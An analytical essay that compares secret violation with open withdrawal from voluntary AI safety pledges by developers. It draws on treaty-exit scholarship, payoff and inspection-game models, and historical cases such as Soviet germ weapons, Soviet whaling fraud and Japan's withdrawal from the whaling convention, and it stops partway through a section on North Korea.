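# Secret Violation or Open Withdrawal: How AI Developers Abandon Voluntary Safety Commitments

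## What is the difference between breaking a pledge in secret and leaving it openly?

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about safety practices that no law required the company to make. Developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, have made many such pledges since 2023. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, publish their findings and, in the extreme case, hold a model back. Governments brokered some of these pledges, and the companies wrote others themselves.

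A pledge that demanded little of a company when it signed can become hard to keep later, for example when a rival is about to release first or when testing would delay a product by months. The company can still keep the pledge, or it can abandon it in one of two ways. In covert non-compliance, it fails to do what the pledge requires while letting others believe that it still complies. In open withdrawal, it announces that it will no longer follow the pledge, or a central part of it. Both may put the same untested model on the market, but only open withdrawal tells governments, customers and rival developers that the company has stopped complying, so that they can respond.

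### Why leave in public at all?

The law professor Laurence Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, asked why any government would choose "public exit if private cheating is both available and unlikely to be detected." A government that withdraws from a treaty has to tell its partners, while treaty monitoring and penalties are generally weak. Governments do withdraw openly, though not often. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, reports 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, from only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral agreements counted.

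The difference is partly legal. When a treaty allows exit, a state can lawfully leave it but not breach it. If a state leaves with proper notice, the other parties cannot take it to the treaty's tribunal for ceasing to perform, impose the treaty's sanctions, or respond with violations of their own. They can still try to exclude it from the treaty's benefits or put pressure on it outside the treaty. But most exit clauses require notice, usually of six or twelve months, during which the state must still perform in full. After leaving, it remains responsible for any earlier violations.

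A state can also use withdrawal, or the threat of it, to bargain for different terms. A secret violation can't serve this purpose because nobody else knows about it. The United States left the UN's labour and cultural organisations in the 1970s and 1980s, pressed them to change, and later rejoined.

On reputation, Helfer argues that a state which follows the exit procedure and explains itself shows some respect for the rules, because it could have cheated instead. If it seldom leaves treaties, its partners should treat the departure much as they would treat a refusal to join in the first place. But he allows that exit can hurt a state's reputation as much as breach, or more. A state that leaves treaty after treaty comes to be seen as one that breaks them. A state that waits until its partners have performed and then withdraws before its own turn is exploiting the agreement, and giving formal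 notice does little for its reputation. Withdrawal is easiest to defend when circumstances have changed in a way that nobody foresaw.

Helfer's two remaining distinctions concern who acts and how negotiators write treaties. A legislature, a court or a careless ministry can put a country in breach, whereas formal withdrawal may belong to different officials (in the United States, on the conventional view, to the President). An exit clause works as insurance, so states may promise more when they know they can leave.

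The legal difference between secret violation and open withdrawal is much smaller for a company pledge than for a treaty, because leaving a voluntary pledge is ordinarily lawful and no treaty-style tribunal hears cases against companies that break one. But a secret violation may still carry a legal risk that open withdrawal does not, because it leaves standing a public statement the company knows to be untrue, and consumer-protection agencies pursue deceptive statements. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of several AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It is harder to say whether a broken safety pledge would count as deception, though this may matter less because some newer laws hold developers to their own published safety policies.

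Leaving a corporate pledge is not always as public as leaving a treaty. A state notifies its treaty partners or the official who keeps the treaty, but a company may have nobody to notify and can change a document on its own website in an afternoon. If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must give twelve months' notice. Corporate pledges have no such default rule, so a company has options between secret violation and open withdrawal that a treaty member mostly lacks.

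Reputation carries over best from treaties to company pledges, and it probably matters more for pledges because there is less law to hold companies to them. But Helfer's argument that exit signals respect for rules depends on the treaty having an exit clause and the state following it. A company leaving a pledge that has no exit procedure cannot earn credit for following one, though it can still voluntarily give notice and reasons. Observers will then ask, as Helfer would of a state, whether something unforeseen happened or whether the company enjoyed the goodwill while the pledge was easy to keep and left as soon as it became hard.

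His point about who acts fits companies well. A team that is short of time can break a testing pledge by skipping a test, without any decision at the top, but announcing a withdrawal requires a decision by the leadership. Some secret violations are therefore not part of any strategy. The idea of leaving as a bargaining tactic applies less well to companies. A developer could say that it will leave unless rivals take comparable precautions, but it has no membership dues to withhold and often no common body to reform.

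### From compliance to open breach

Secret violation and open withdrawal are two of several ways a developer can treat a pledge. The table lists them in rough order of openness, starting with compliance as the baseline. The examples are invented and all concern one imaginary pledge: "We will test every new model for dangerous capabilities before we release it."

| Conduct | What it means | Invented example |
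|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The company does what it promised | The company finishes the tests and then releases the model. |
| Covert non-compliance | It fails to do so and lets others believe otherwise | The company skips the tests and lets customers assume that they took place. |
| Contested reading | Outsiders call the conduct a breach and the company calls it compliance, because the wording allows dispute | The company tests an early version, releases a later one and maintains that they are the same model. |
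| Quiet revision | It changes the text in public without drawing attention to what it weakened | The company replaces "every new model" with "major new models" and describes the edit as a clarification. |
| Open withdrawal | It announces that it is leaving the pledge or a central part of it | The company announces that from next month it will no longer test before release. |
| Open breach | It violates the pledge in plain view while the pledge still stands | The company releases an untested model and admits that it has broken its promise. |

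The boundaries between the rows are not always clear. A contested reading is open only if outsiders know the facts. If the company in the third example never discloses that it tested an earlier version, its conduct is covert non-compliance, with a defence prepared in advance. A quiet revision that weakens the text before a release changes the promise, while one made afterwards may cover up a violation that has already happened. A party can also move from one category to another over time. Helfer notes that the United States accused North Korea of violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for several years before it withdrew, which makes the later withdrawal look much more like a breach.

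Open breach is the oddest choice. Helfer calls such violations "noisy" and observes that a state may use them to force a revision, though they are likely to do the state more harm than exit would, because a public violation invites sanctions. That difference is smaller for a company that faces no sanctions. Such a company might prefer to admit that it missed one test and keep the pledge for its next model, which would be an open breach even though the company doesn't want to withdraw.

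### The pledges at issue

Whether a developer can break a pledge in secret or leave it openly depends heavily on the text it signed. The oldest of the main texts is the set of commitments the Biden administration announced in July 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* lists the seven signers as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

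The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises. The signers agree to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), covering risks including biological, chemical, radiological and cyber ones. They agree to share information about risks with governments and each other, protect the weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agree to provide ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

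A company could leave out a good deal of testing and still argue that it had complied, because the promises are limited in scope. Where a promise mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful" than the company's most advanced existing model, so it doesn't cover a cheaper, less powerful one. The red-teaming promise covers "major public releases" and the reporting promise covers "significant" ones, but neither word is defined.

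The text has no procedure for leaving or for amending it, and it names nobody to check compliance. The closest it comes to outside verification is requiring companies to publish reports, which they write themselves. The companies intend the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force, but the drafters did not specify which government's regulations. Several American states are now legislating on AI safety, so a signer might argue that part of the pledge has lapsed, and it could act on that view without announcing anything. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described the commitments as temporary, "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Three years later, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* still listed them among the building blocks for a future national system.

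The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, had signers from outside the United States. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI among the 16 signers. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* adds Anthropic and IBM. The companies agreed to assess their models' risks before and during training and at deployment, to set thresholds, and to publish how they would measure the risks. Their final promise, the most demanding of the period, was not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

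The word "sufficiently" causes difficulty because the Seoul signers left each company to decide how to measure it. Much of the pledge's practical content therefore comes from documents that the companies write and can change.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Its central device is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which specified duties take effect. A framework might require, for instance, stronger protection against theft and misuse before the release of a model that can give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Such a rule is more specific than anything in the 2023 White House text, so a violation is easier to describe. But the developer ordinarily runs or commissions the tests and judges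 whether the model has reached the threshold. As the only signatory, it can also issue a new version without anyone's consent, as Anthropic did with version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. Readers then have to compare the two versions to see what was removed.

The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. It fits on one page and has four layers. Each company is to monitor its models in training and in use, including for unintended hacking; assign an internal team to make sure the monitoring works; bring in an independent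 external auditor or evaluator; and have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is a firmer promise in some lines than in others. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that it says companies "should" adopt the four layers and that it has no legal weight. But the passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) include the sentence "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. A company accused of ignoring the Accord could cite the first wording, and its critics could cite the second.

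Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The administration announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The summary in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists no procedure for leaving or amending it, only the remark that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Trump had promised to name an overseer, and on 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and three other officials. Its stated task is to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, not to inspect the signers.

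The Accord has since become more specific. On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies, and the White House published deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

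The dates make some violations much easier to see, such as failing to have an auditor on 1 January. The commitment on board committees is weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January to review compliance. The auditors report to the company's own board, so an outsider could learn that a developer had hired an auditor without ever learning what the auditor found.

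## When does secret violation pay better than leaving?

A company that announces it is leaving a pledge faces consequences immediately. If it secretly violates the pledge instead, it loses little unless someone finds out, in which case it usually loses more than it would have by leaving. The choice depends on how much the company would lose by leaving, how much it would lose if caught, and how likely it is to be caught.

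A simple payoff comparison shows how these quantities interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the research literature.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Value to the company of being believed to keep the pledge, such as customers' trust | 10 |
| G | Saving from not keeping it, such as an earlier release | 8 |
| X | Exit cost: what the company loses by announcing that it is leaving | 6 |
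| H | Cost of hiding a violation | 1 |
| P | Extra penalty if caught, on top of losing S | 5 |
| p | Detection probability: the chance that a hidden violation becomes known to those who would penalise it | varies |

The three choices are then worth:

- Comply: S
- Leave openly: G + S − X
- Violate secretly: G + S − H − p(S + P)

The payoff for leaving includes S because X already accounts for the goodwill the company loses by leaving. With X at 6 and S at 10, the company keeps some goodwill, perhaps because some customers never cared about the pledge or others give the company credit for candour. A company caught violating the pledge loses all of S and incurs P as well.

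Complying gives 10 and leaving gives 12. Secret violation gives 14 if the detection probability p is 0.2, but only 11 if p is 0.4. Secret violation and leaving give the same amount when p is one third. In general, secret violation gives more than leaving when p is below (X − H)/(S + P).

The saving G does not appear in that condition because the company gets the same saving whether it leaves or cheats. Commercial pressure still affects whether a company abandons its pledge, because leaving beats complying only when G is larger than X.

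The p that matters is the company's own estimate of the chance of discovery, so managers who overrate their ability to keep a secret will cheat more often than the true odds justify. The estimate also has to cover the whole period for which the violation must stay hidden. A 20 per cent chance of discovery each year becomes 36 per cent over two years, which is above the one-third threshold in the example.

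### What happens when leaving becomes more expensive

Suppose critics, customers or officials punish open withdrawal more severely, so that X rises from 6 to 9. The payoff from leaving is then 9, less than the 10 from complying, so the company will not leave whatever the detection probability p. It cheats if p is below 7/15 (about 0.47) and complies if p is higher.

| Detection probability | Best choice if leaving costs 6 | Best choice if leaving costs 9 |
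|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Violate secretly | Violate secretly |
| Between 1/3 and 7/15 | Leave openly | Violate secretly |
| Above 7/15 | Leave openly | Comply |

Harsher punishment for open withdrawal therefore leads developers to comply where detection is good and to cheat more where it is poorer. In the middle row, it leads a company that would have told the public to deceive it instead. Critics who denounce a developer for openly weakening a pledge also make every other developer expect harsher punishment for withdrawing. Whether that helps depends on how easily the others could cheat unnoticed.

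A larger penalty for being caught doesn't have this drawback. If P rises from 5 to 15 while leaving costs 6, the threshold falls from one third to one fifth, and some companies that would have cheated leave openly instead. Detection deters somewhat even when P is zero, because a caught violator still loses S. The company in the example would then cheat only if the probability of detection were below one half.

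### More demanding pledges need more enforcement

Many treaty scholars have doubted that penalties matter much. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others argued that states generally comply with their agreements even though enforcement is rare. They attributed most violations to ambiguous texts, limited capacity and social or economic change. They recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

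Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that this record has a selection problem, because states choose which treaties to sign. They gave the analogy of a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

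Their equivalent of musical difficulty is "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the agreement for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts get deeper.

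The same pattern appears in the payoff comparison, where a more demanding pledge has a larger G. If we leave aside open exit, secret violation pays better than compliance when p is below (G − H)/(S + P). When the saving, G, is 2, a detection probability of 7 per cent is enough to make the company comply. When G is 8, the probability has to reach 47 per cent, and when G is 16, detection has to be certain.

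The selection problem is probably worse for AI companies than for states. A state has to negotiate with partners who may want a stricter treaty, whereas a developer can write its safety framework alone and promise only the tests it already runs. High compliance would then be weak evidence that the pledge had changed anything. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating a treaty's depth by comparing its requirements with what the parties were doing when they signed, or with the earlier trend. For a developer, that would mean comparing the promised tests with those it ran beforehand.

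Downs and colleagues' account of punishment fits companies less well than countries. A country that raises its tariffs in retaliation hurts the country that cheated. If developers respond to a rival's skipped safety tests by skipping their own, they may take away its head start, but they also expose the public to more untested models. Governments, customers, investors and employees are better placed to impose a penalty. Downs and colleagues' condition still applies to that penalty, which deters only if the violator loses at least as much as it gained, but nothing ensures that the penalty will be that large.

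### Why a larger penalty can lead to fewer inspections

So far the detection probability has been fixed, but in practice it depends partly on people who decide whether checking is worth doing. Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game, in which an inspector chooses whether to check and the other player chooses whether to cheat, neither knowing the other's choice.

If the company would lose 9 by leaving, it chooses only between complying and cheating. The inspector loses c by checking and gains b, which is larger than c, by catching a violator. A check always finds a violation if there is one. If the company cheats with probability q, the inspector gains qb − c on average by checking and nothing by not checking.

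In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the company cheats at a rate q equal to c/b. If q were higher, the inspector would always check and the company would do better to comply; if it were lower, the inspector would never check and the company would do better to cheat. With a checking cost of c = 1 and a catch worth b = 5, the company cheats one time in five.

The company's payoffs determine how often the inspector checks. The company gains 7 by cheating (G − H) and loses 15 if a check catches it (S + P), so the inspector must check with probability 7/15 to leave the company indifferent. If P rises from 5 to 20, a caught cheater loses 30, and the inspector needs to check only half as often. The rate of cheating stays at one in five because c and b have not changed.

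Raising the penalty alone therefore mainly reduces how often inspectors check. Cheating falls if checks become cheaper or if inspectors gain more from catching a violation. It rises if checks often miss violations. If a check detects a violation only half the time, the equilibrium rate of cheating doubles to 2c/b. The result also assumes that inspectors can check less often when they expect less cheating. If a law or contract fixes the number of checks in advance, a larger penalty does deter cheating.

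For AI pledges, b, the inspector's gain from catching a violation, varies widely among inspectors. A journalist who exposes a developer gets a story, while an auditor paid by the developer may lose a client. If the gain is smaller than the burden of checking, nobody checks, and even an enormous penalty has no effect. That burden can be large, since a developer may fear that inspectors will leak its technical secrets.

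### A temporary way out

A company under pressure may want relief from one demanding promise without abandoning the whole pledge. Trade agreements address a similar problem with escape clauses, which let a party suspend or lower its commitments under stated conditions without leaving. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models when such clauses help.

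In their model, two governments have agreed to keep trade barriers low. In each period, domestic firms press for protection with a strength that nobody could predict when the governments signed. An escape clause lets a government openly suspend its commitment for one period if it pays a cost. The government keeps the agreement when the pressure is weak, but when the gain from protection exceeds the cost, it pays, protects its industry and returns to the agreement afterwards. Its partner tolerates this because it may later need the clause itself.

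If the penalty for using an escape clause is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement altogether, but if it is too low, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the main escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurt or face equivalent retaliation. Duties against "dumped" goods (imports sold below fair value) were usually a cheaper way to get protection. Rosendorff and Milner count 92 American cases under the main domestic escape clause between 1975 and 1990 (about six a year) and 77 antidumping petitions between 1994 and 1999 (about thirteen a year), although other things also changed between the two periods.

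In the payoff comparison, an escape clause works like a temporary withdrawal that reduces the company's payoff by less than a permanent one. Suppose that using the clause reduces the payoff by 3. Suspension then gives 15, which beats secret violation at any detection probability above 2/15. A company that would have cheated at a detection probability of 0.2, for a payoff of 14, now suspends its promise openly. But some companies that would have complied also suspend their promises. At a detection probability of 0.4, a company that saves only 4 by not testing would suspend the pledge if it had an escape clause, but would otherwise keep it.

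Rosendorff and Milner show that an escape clause can prevent open abandonment, but in their model governments can see each other's defections. The payoff comparison implies that such a clause can also replace secret cheating, which they did not test.

Rosendorff and Milner's argument about uncertainty also applies to AI developers, who can't know when they make a pledge how soon a rival will release a competing model. But it is harder to make a developer compensate others for escaping its pledge. In trade, an exporter who loses sales has a strong reason to demand compensation, and the trade institution can check that the escaping country provides it. Rosendorff and Milner stress that this compensation has to be visible, because otherwise the country's partners cannot distinguish a legitimate escape from a defection. People exposed to an untested AI model have no comparable claim on the developer,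 and a voluntary pledge may have no institution overseeing it. A competitor clause, which applies when rival developers do not take comparable precautions, could be especially easy to use without penalty if the company itself judges what its rivals are doing.

### Secrecy can keep rivals in line

A developer that secretly skips its tests saves time and may also gain a head start, because its rivals go on testing. If it announces its exit, they may stop testing too, and it would then lose that head start.

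In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow describes how such a release might work among states. Each state needs a certain level of compliance by others to make its own worthwhile. It can't observe their compliance directly, so it estimates it from how strictly the agreement provides for verification and how many violations have come to light. If the estimate falls below the level it needs, it starts violating too. Kaplow tested this on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime and found strong support. He doesn't expect the same pattern where one state's violation gives others little direct reason to copy it, as when a government abuses its own citizens.

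As in arms control, companies that pledge to test models before release have reason to watch each other, because a rival that skips its tests can get to market sooner. They have much less reason to check whether a rival is keeping a pledge to fund research on societal risks. The value of secrecy therefore depends on which pledge a company wants to break.

To include this effect in the payoff comparison, suppose rivals' restraint is worth 3 to the company, which loses this amount if it leaves or is caught. With the original exit cost of 6, leaving gives 9 instead of 12, which is less than complying. The company cheats if p is below 7/18 (about 0.39) and complies otherwise. Rivals' restraint has the same effect as a higher exit cost, even if no customer or official punishes the departure. The effect disappears if rivals have already stopped keeping the pledge, or if they would keep it anyway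 to attract cautious customers.

### When the person who finds a violation keeps quiet

Someone who discovers a violation and wants the rule to survive may also fear that exposing the violation will encourage more. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that this can happen in two ways. In what they call the pessimism mechanism, others learn that the rule is broken more often than they thought and expect less disgrace for breaking it themselves. In the threat mechanism, others learn of a violation that endangers them directly, as when a neighbour builds nuclear weapons, and they violate the rule to defend themselves.

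One model has a violator, an observer that might follow its example, and an enforcer that knows more than the observer. The enforcer's best choice depends on whether it can force the violator to comply again and whether the observer would otherwise copy the violation.

| | Violator would return to compliance | Violator would not |
|---|---|---|
| Others unlikely to follow | Publicise | Publicise |
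| Others likely to follow | Publicise | Hide |

Carnegie and Carson compared these predictions with declassified American documents on nuclear programmes. When the United States learned in 1975 that South Korea was moving towards a bomb, officials feared that Japan and North Korea would respond. But they believed they could stop the programme because South Korea depended on American trade, loans and military protection. They consulted potential nuclear suppliers, let the story reach the press and threatened to cut military aid. South Korea suspended the weapons programme in December 1976. American officials kept quiet about programmes in India and, during the 1980s, Iraq, where they saw little chance of stopping them and a risk that other countries would follow.

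The documents are good evidence of what officials believed, but not of how many countries would have followed if the United States had spoken out. Hiding violations also makes the enforcer's silence less reassuring once others know that it sometimes hides them. Carnegie and Carson show in a supplement to the article that hiding a violation gains the enforcer nothing if the observer already knows everyone's incentives, because the observer can work out that a violation has taken place.

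Several of the conditions for this behaviour seem to hold among AI developers. There are few leading companies, so one violation is a large part of the industry's record. Their safety pledges are also recent, and Carnegie and Carson expect norms to be most fragile in their early years. Finally, a company that skips a safety test can threaten its rivals commercially. A government agency or auditor that discovered a skipped test might therefore worry that publicity would prompt other developers to skip their own tests, especially if it had no power to make the first company run the test.

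An intelligence agency may be the only outsider that knows about a weapons programme, which lets it keep the programme secret. An AI auditor has less control, because a developer's employees can go to the press whatever the auditor decides. Exposure can also lead a government to replace a failed voluntary pledge with a law, and rivals would then no longer have the option of following the violator. It is therefore still unclear whether publicity spreads non-compliance among AI companies, and evidence about nuclear weapons can't settle the question. Either way, the payoff comparison should use a detection probability lower than the chance that somebody finds out, because that person may decide not to tell.

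### Hiding for lack of an excuse

A government may also hide a violation because it has no acceptable justification to offer. *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020), by the political scientist Michael Poznansky, compares two covert American attempts to overthrow foreign governments, in Cuba in 1961 and in Chile from 1970 to 1973, with two open interventions, according to a review in Responsible Statecraft (2021). By the reviewer's account, even cynical leaders felt they had to appear to follow the rules.

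The timing supports Poznansky's legal explanation. States became more reluctant to overthrow governments openly after international law codified non-intervention in the mid-twentieth century, according to the publisher's summary reproduced by the legal-history blog ESCLH (2020). A government that has no usable legal excuse for acting openly has a reason to feign compliance. In an interview with the Cato Institute, Poznansky also discussed the "hypocrisy costs" of frequently violating a principle. For a company, these would be part of P, and they would probably be highest for a developer that advertises itself as more careful than its competitors.

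Whether an AI company can excuse a violation depends on how its pledge is worded. If it has promised to test "significant" releases, it doesn't need to hide a skipped test, because it can admit it and argue that the release was not significant. A promise to test every model for a named danger before release leaves much less room for argument. Precise wording makes a violation easier to prove, but by removing the excuse, it may also lead a company to hide the violation rather than openly dispute what the pledge means, unless detection improves as well.

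The comparison with covert action has limits. Non-intervention is a binding rule of international law, which a state can't cancel by announcement. A developer can usually withdraw its own pledge, so even a company with no excuse for breaking it has the honest option of leaving openly, which a government planning a coup lacks.

### When secrecy is useless or unplanned

Some violations bring no benefit unless others know about them. A developer that has promised not to sell its models for a certain use can't win customers for that use without telling them it now allows it. It might tell a few in confidence, but each one could expose it. The cost of hiding, H, is then no longer small, and leaving openly becomes more attractive.

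A company can also use open exit to obtain new terms, a benefit that the comparison omits. Helfer gives the example of the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization. The United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old trade agreement, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new one as a single package. Developing countries had to accept obligations they might otherwise have refused. The tactic relied on the size of the American and European markets. One developer among many could hardly repeat it, but several leading developers acting together might, because a safety pledge without them would be worth little to anyone else. Such a group should subtract the value of the new terms it expects from X.

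Other violations involve no calculation, such as when an overstretched team skips a test. Larger penalties do little to fix a lack of capacity, and the technical and financial help that Chayes and Chayes recommended for states seems more suitable. But once the developer's leaders learn of the missed test, they can either disclose and repair the failure or say nothing and take on the burdens and risks of secret violation. The longer they say nothing, the harder it becomes to convince anyone that the original failure was an accident.

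## What have states done when a treaty no longer suited them?

Governments have abandoned treaties for far longer than AI companies have made pledges. In several cases, defectors, scientists or later governments have revealed what officials had hidden. The Soviet Union and North Korea violated treaties in secret, and the United States accuses Russia of doing the same. Japan and, more recently, five European countries withdrew openly. These governments acted differently partly because of their chances of being caught and partly because of what each hoped to gain.

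### Germ weapons under a treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. Britain proposed it in July 1969, and the United States renounced such weapons that November. The British draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviet Union signed in April 1972, months after its leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own germ weapons programme at the end of 1971. The treaty took effect in March 1975.

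The expanded programme used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier or hardier than natural strains. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that reported to the military, ran much of it under the cover of the pharmaceutical industry. Very few officers knew about it, even on the General Staff. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) reconstructed the decision largely from interviews with former weapons scientists, because official documents are still classified. He lists six factors behind it, including a high probability that the programme would stay secret.

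Secrecy also meant that the weapons could not deter an attack, because the enemy didn't know about them. But it gave the Soviet Union the advantage of surprise, since its enemies would have prepared no vaccines or treatments for the new strains, which the planners seem to have imagined using against the survivors of a nuclear war.

It is harder to say whether Soviet leaders also cheated to keep the United States disarmed. Openly refusing to give up germ weapons might have revived the American programme, which is a good reason to sign and cheat. But many of the people involved seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. All the scientists whom Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed had to attend briefings where the KGB told them that secret American work was continuing. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have known better, though they may not have told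 the decision-makers. A government that thinks its rival is already cheating has no reason to cheat to keep that rival disarmed, but it may feel more justified in cheating.

The first public clue was an anthrax outbreak that killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, some American scientists doubted the accusation because anthrax could also have escaped from a defensive research programme, which the convention allowed. Without a right to inspect the site, nobody could settle the question.

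According to Dybvik (1992), in *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*, the American government reported every year from 1984 that the Soviet Union was violating the convention. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued anyway. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the programme, but the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev still "ducked" the issue when the Americans raised it, as an American official later put it. Russia admitted to the programme only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the work in April 1992, and that September his officials confirmed to American and British diplomats that the programme had existed. The deputy foreign minister said that banned activities had continued until March 1992, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*.

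Russia faced few consequences for this. It promised to let American and British teams visit suspect sites, take samples and interview staff, but Zilinskas reports that the military institutes stayed closed. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia went back to claiming that the Soviet work had been purely defensive. The disclosures harmed the treaty more than they harmed Russia, because they showed how poorly the convention provided for verifying compliance, investigating accusations and punishing violators.

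### False whaling records and Japan's public exit

The Soviet Union also signed the 1946 whaling convention, but from 1948 its fleets killed far more whales than it reported. The inspectors on board were Soviet citizens, and according to *Soviet illegal whaling* (2011), they mostly helped the crews meet their production targets and routinely ignored illegal catches. Over 40 years in the Antarctic, the Soviet Union reported 185,778 whales but killed at least 338,336. In the North Pacific, it reported 169,638 between 1948 and 1979, but *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* used newly discovered industry reports to calculate that it killed at least 190,183.

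International observers began sailing with the factory fleets in 1972, but illegal catches continued. In *New data on Soviet blue whale catches in the eastern North Pacific*, Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell found that Soviet crews killed 17 blue whales off the American west coast that summer without reporting them. They conclude that the observer scheme was inadequate in its first year. Having an observer on board doesn't guarantee detection, though these figures can't show how much more the fleets would have hidden without one.

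In 1993 Alexey Yablokov, a biologist advising President Yeltsin, described the full scale of the fraud to a conference of 1,500 marine scientists. Neither inspectors nor observers had exposed it. The introductory text to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the Soviet whale biologist Berzin, calls the speech "what amounted to a national confession". Researchers could then correct most of the false Antarctic records, largely because some Soviet biologists had preserved the secret originals, according to *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016). The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, so it could not be punished. The damage to whales was lasting, and the North Pacific right whale may never recover.

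The Soviet government had a lawful alternative for much of this. Under the whaling convention, a member that objects to a new rule within 90 days is not bound by it. But an objection is public and gives the other members extra time to object too. If the Soviet Union had openly refused a limit, competing fleets could have done the same. By cheating, it could take extra whales while the others held back, to the extent that they did. Japanese fleets seem to have falsified records as well. In the Southern Hemisphere before 1972, only 2.8 per cent of the female sperm whales in the true Soviet records were long enough to hunt legally, yet Japan reported nearly all of its own catch as legal.

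Japan's later dispute with the whaling commission was public. The commission's ban on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s, and Japan went on killing whales under an exemption for scientific research. Its reading of the treaty was contested, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. In September 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial hunting again. Japan announced on 26 December that it was leaving. The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and Japanese whalers resumed commercial hunting in the country's waters the next day.

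By then, Japan would have gained little from violating the treaty secretly, because campaigners and other governments were following its Antarctic fleet closely and whalers had to sell the meat openly. Leaving the treaty drew protests from governments opposed to whaling, and Japan had to give up the Antarctic hunt because only members could use the research exemption. But the Japanese government could now allow commercial whaling, which it had failed to win by negotiation, and no longer had to describe it as research.

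### North Korea leaves after being caught

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and, in January 1992, agreed to full inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors' findings did not match North Korea's declarations and suggested it had undeclared plutonium, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The IAEA asked to see two more sites, but North Korea refused, saying they were military installations.

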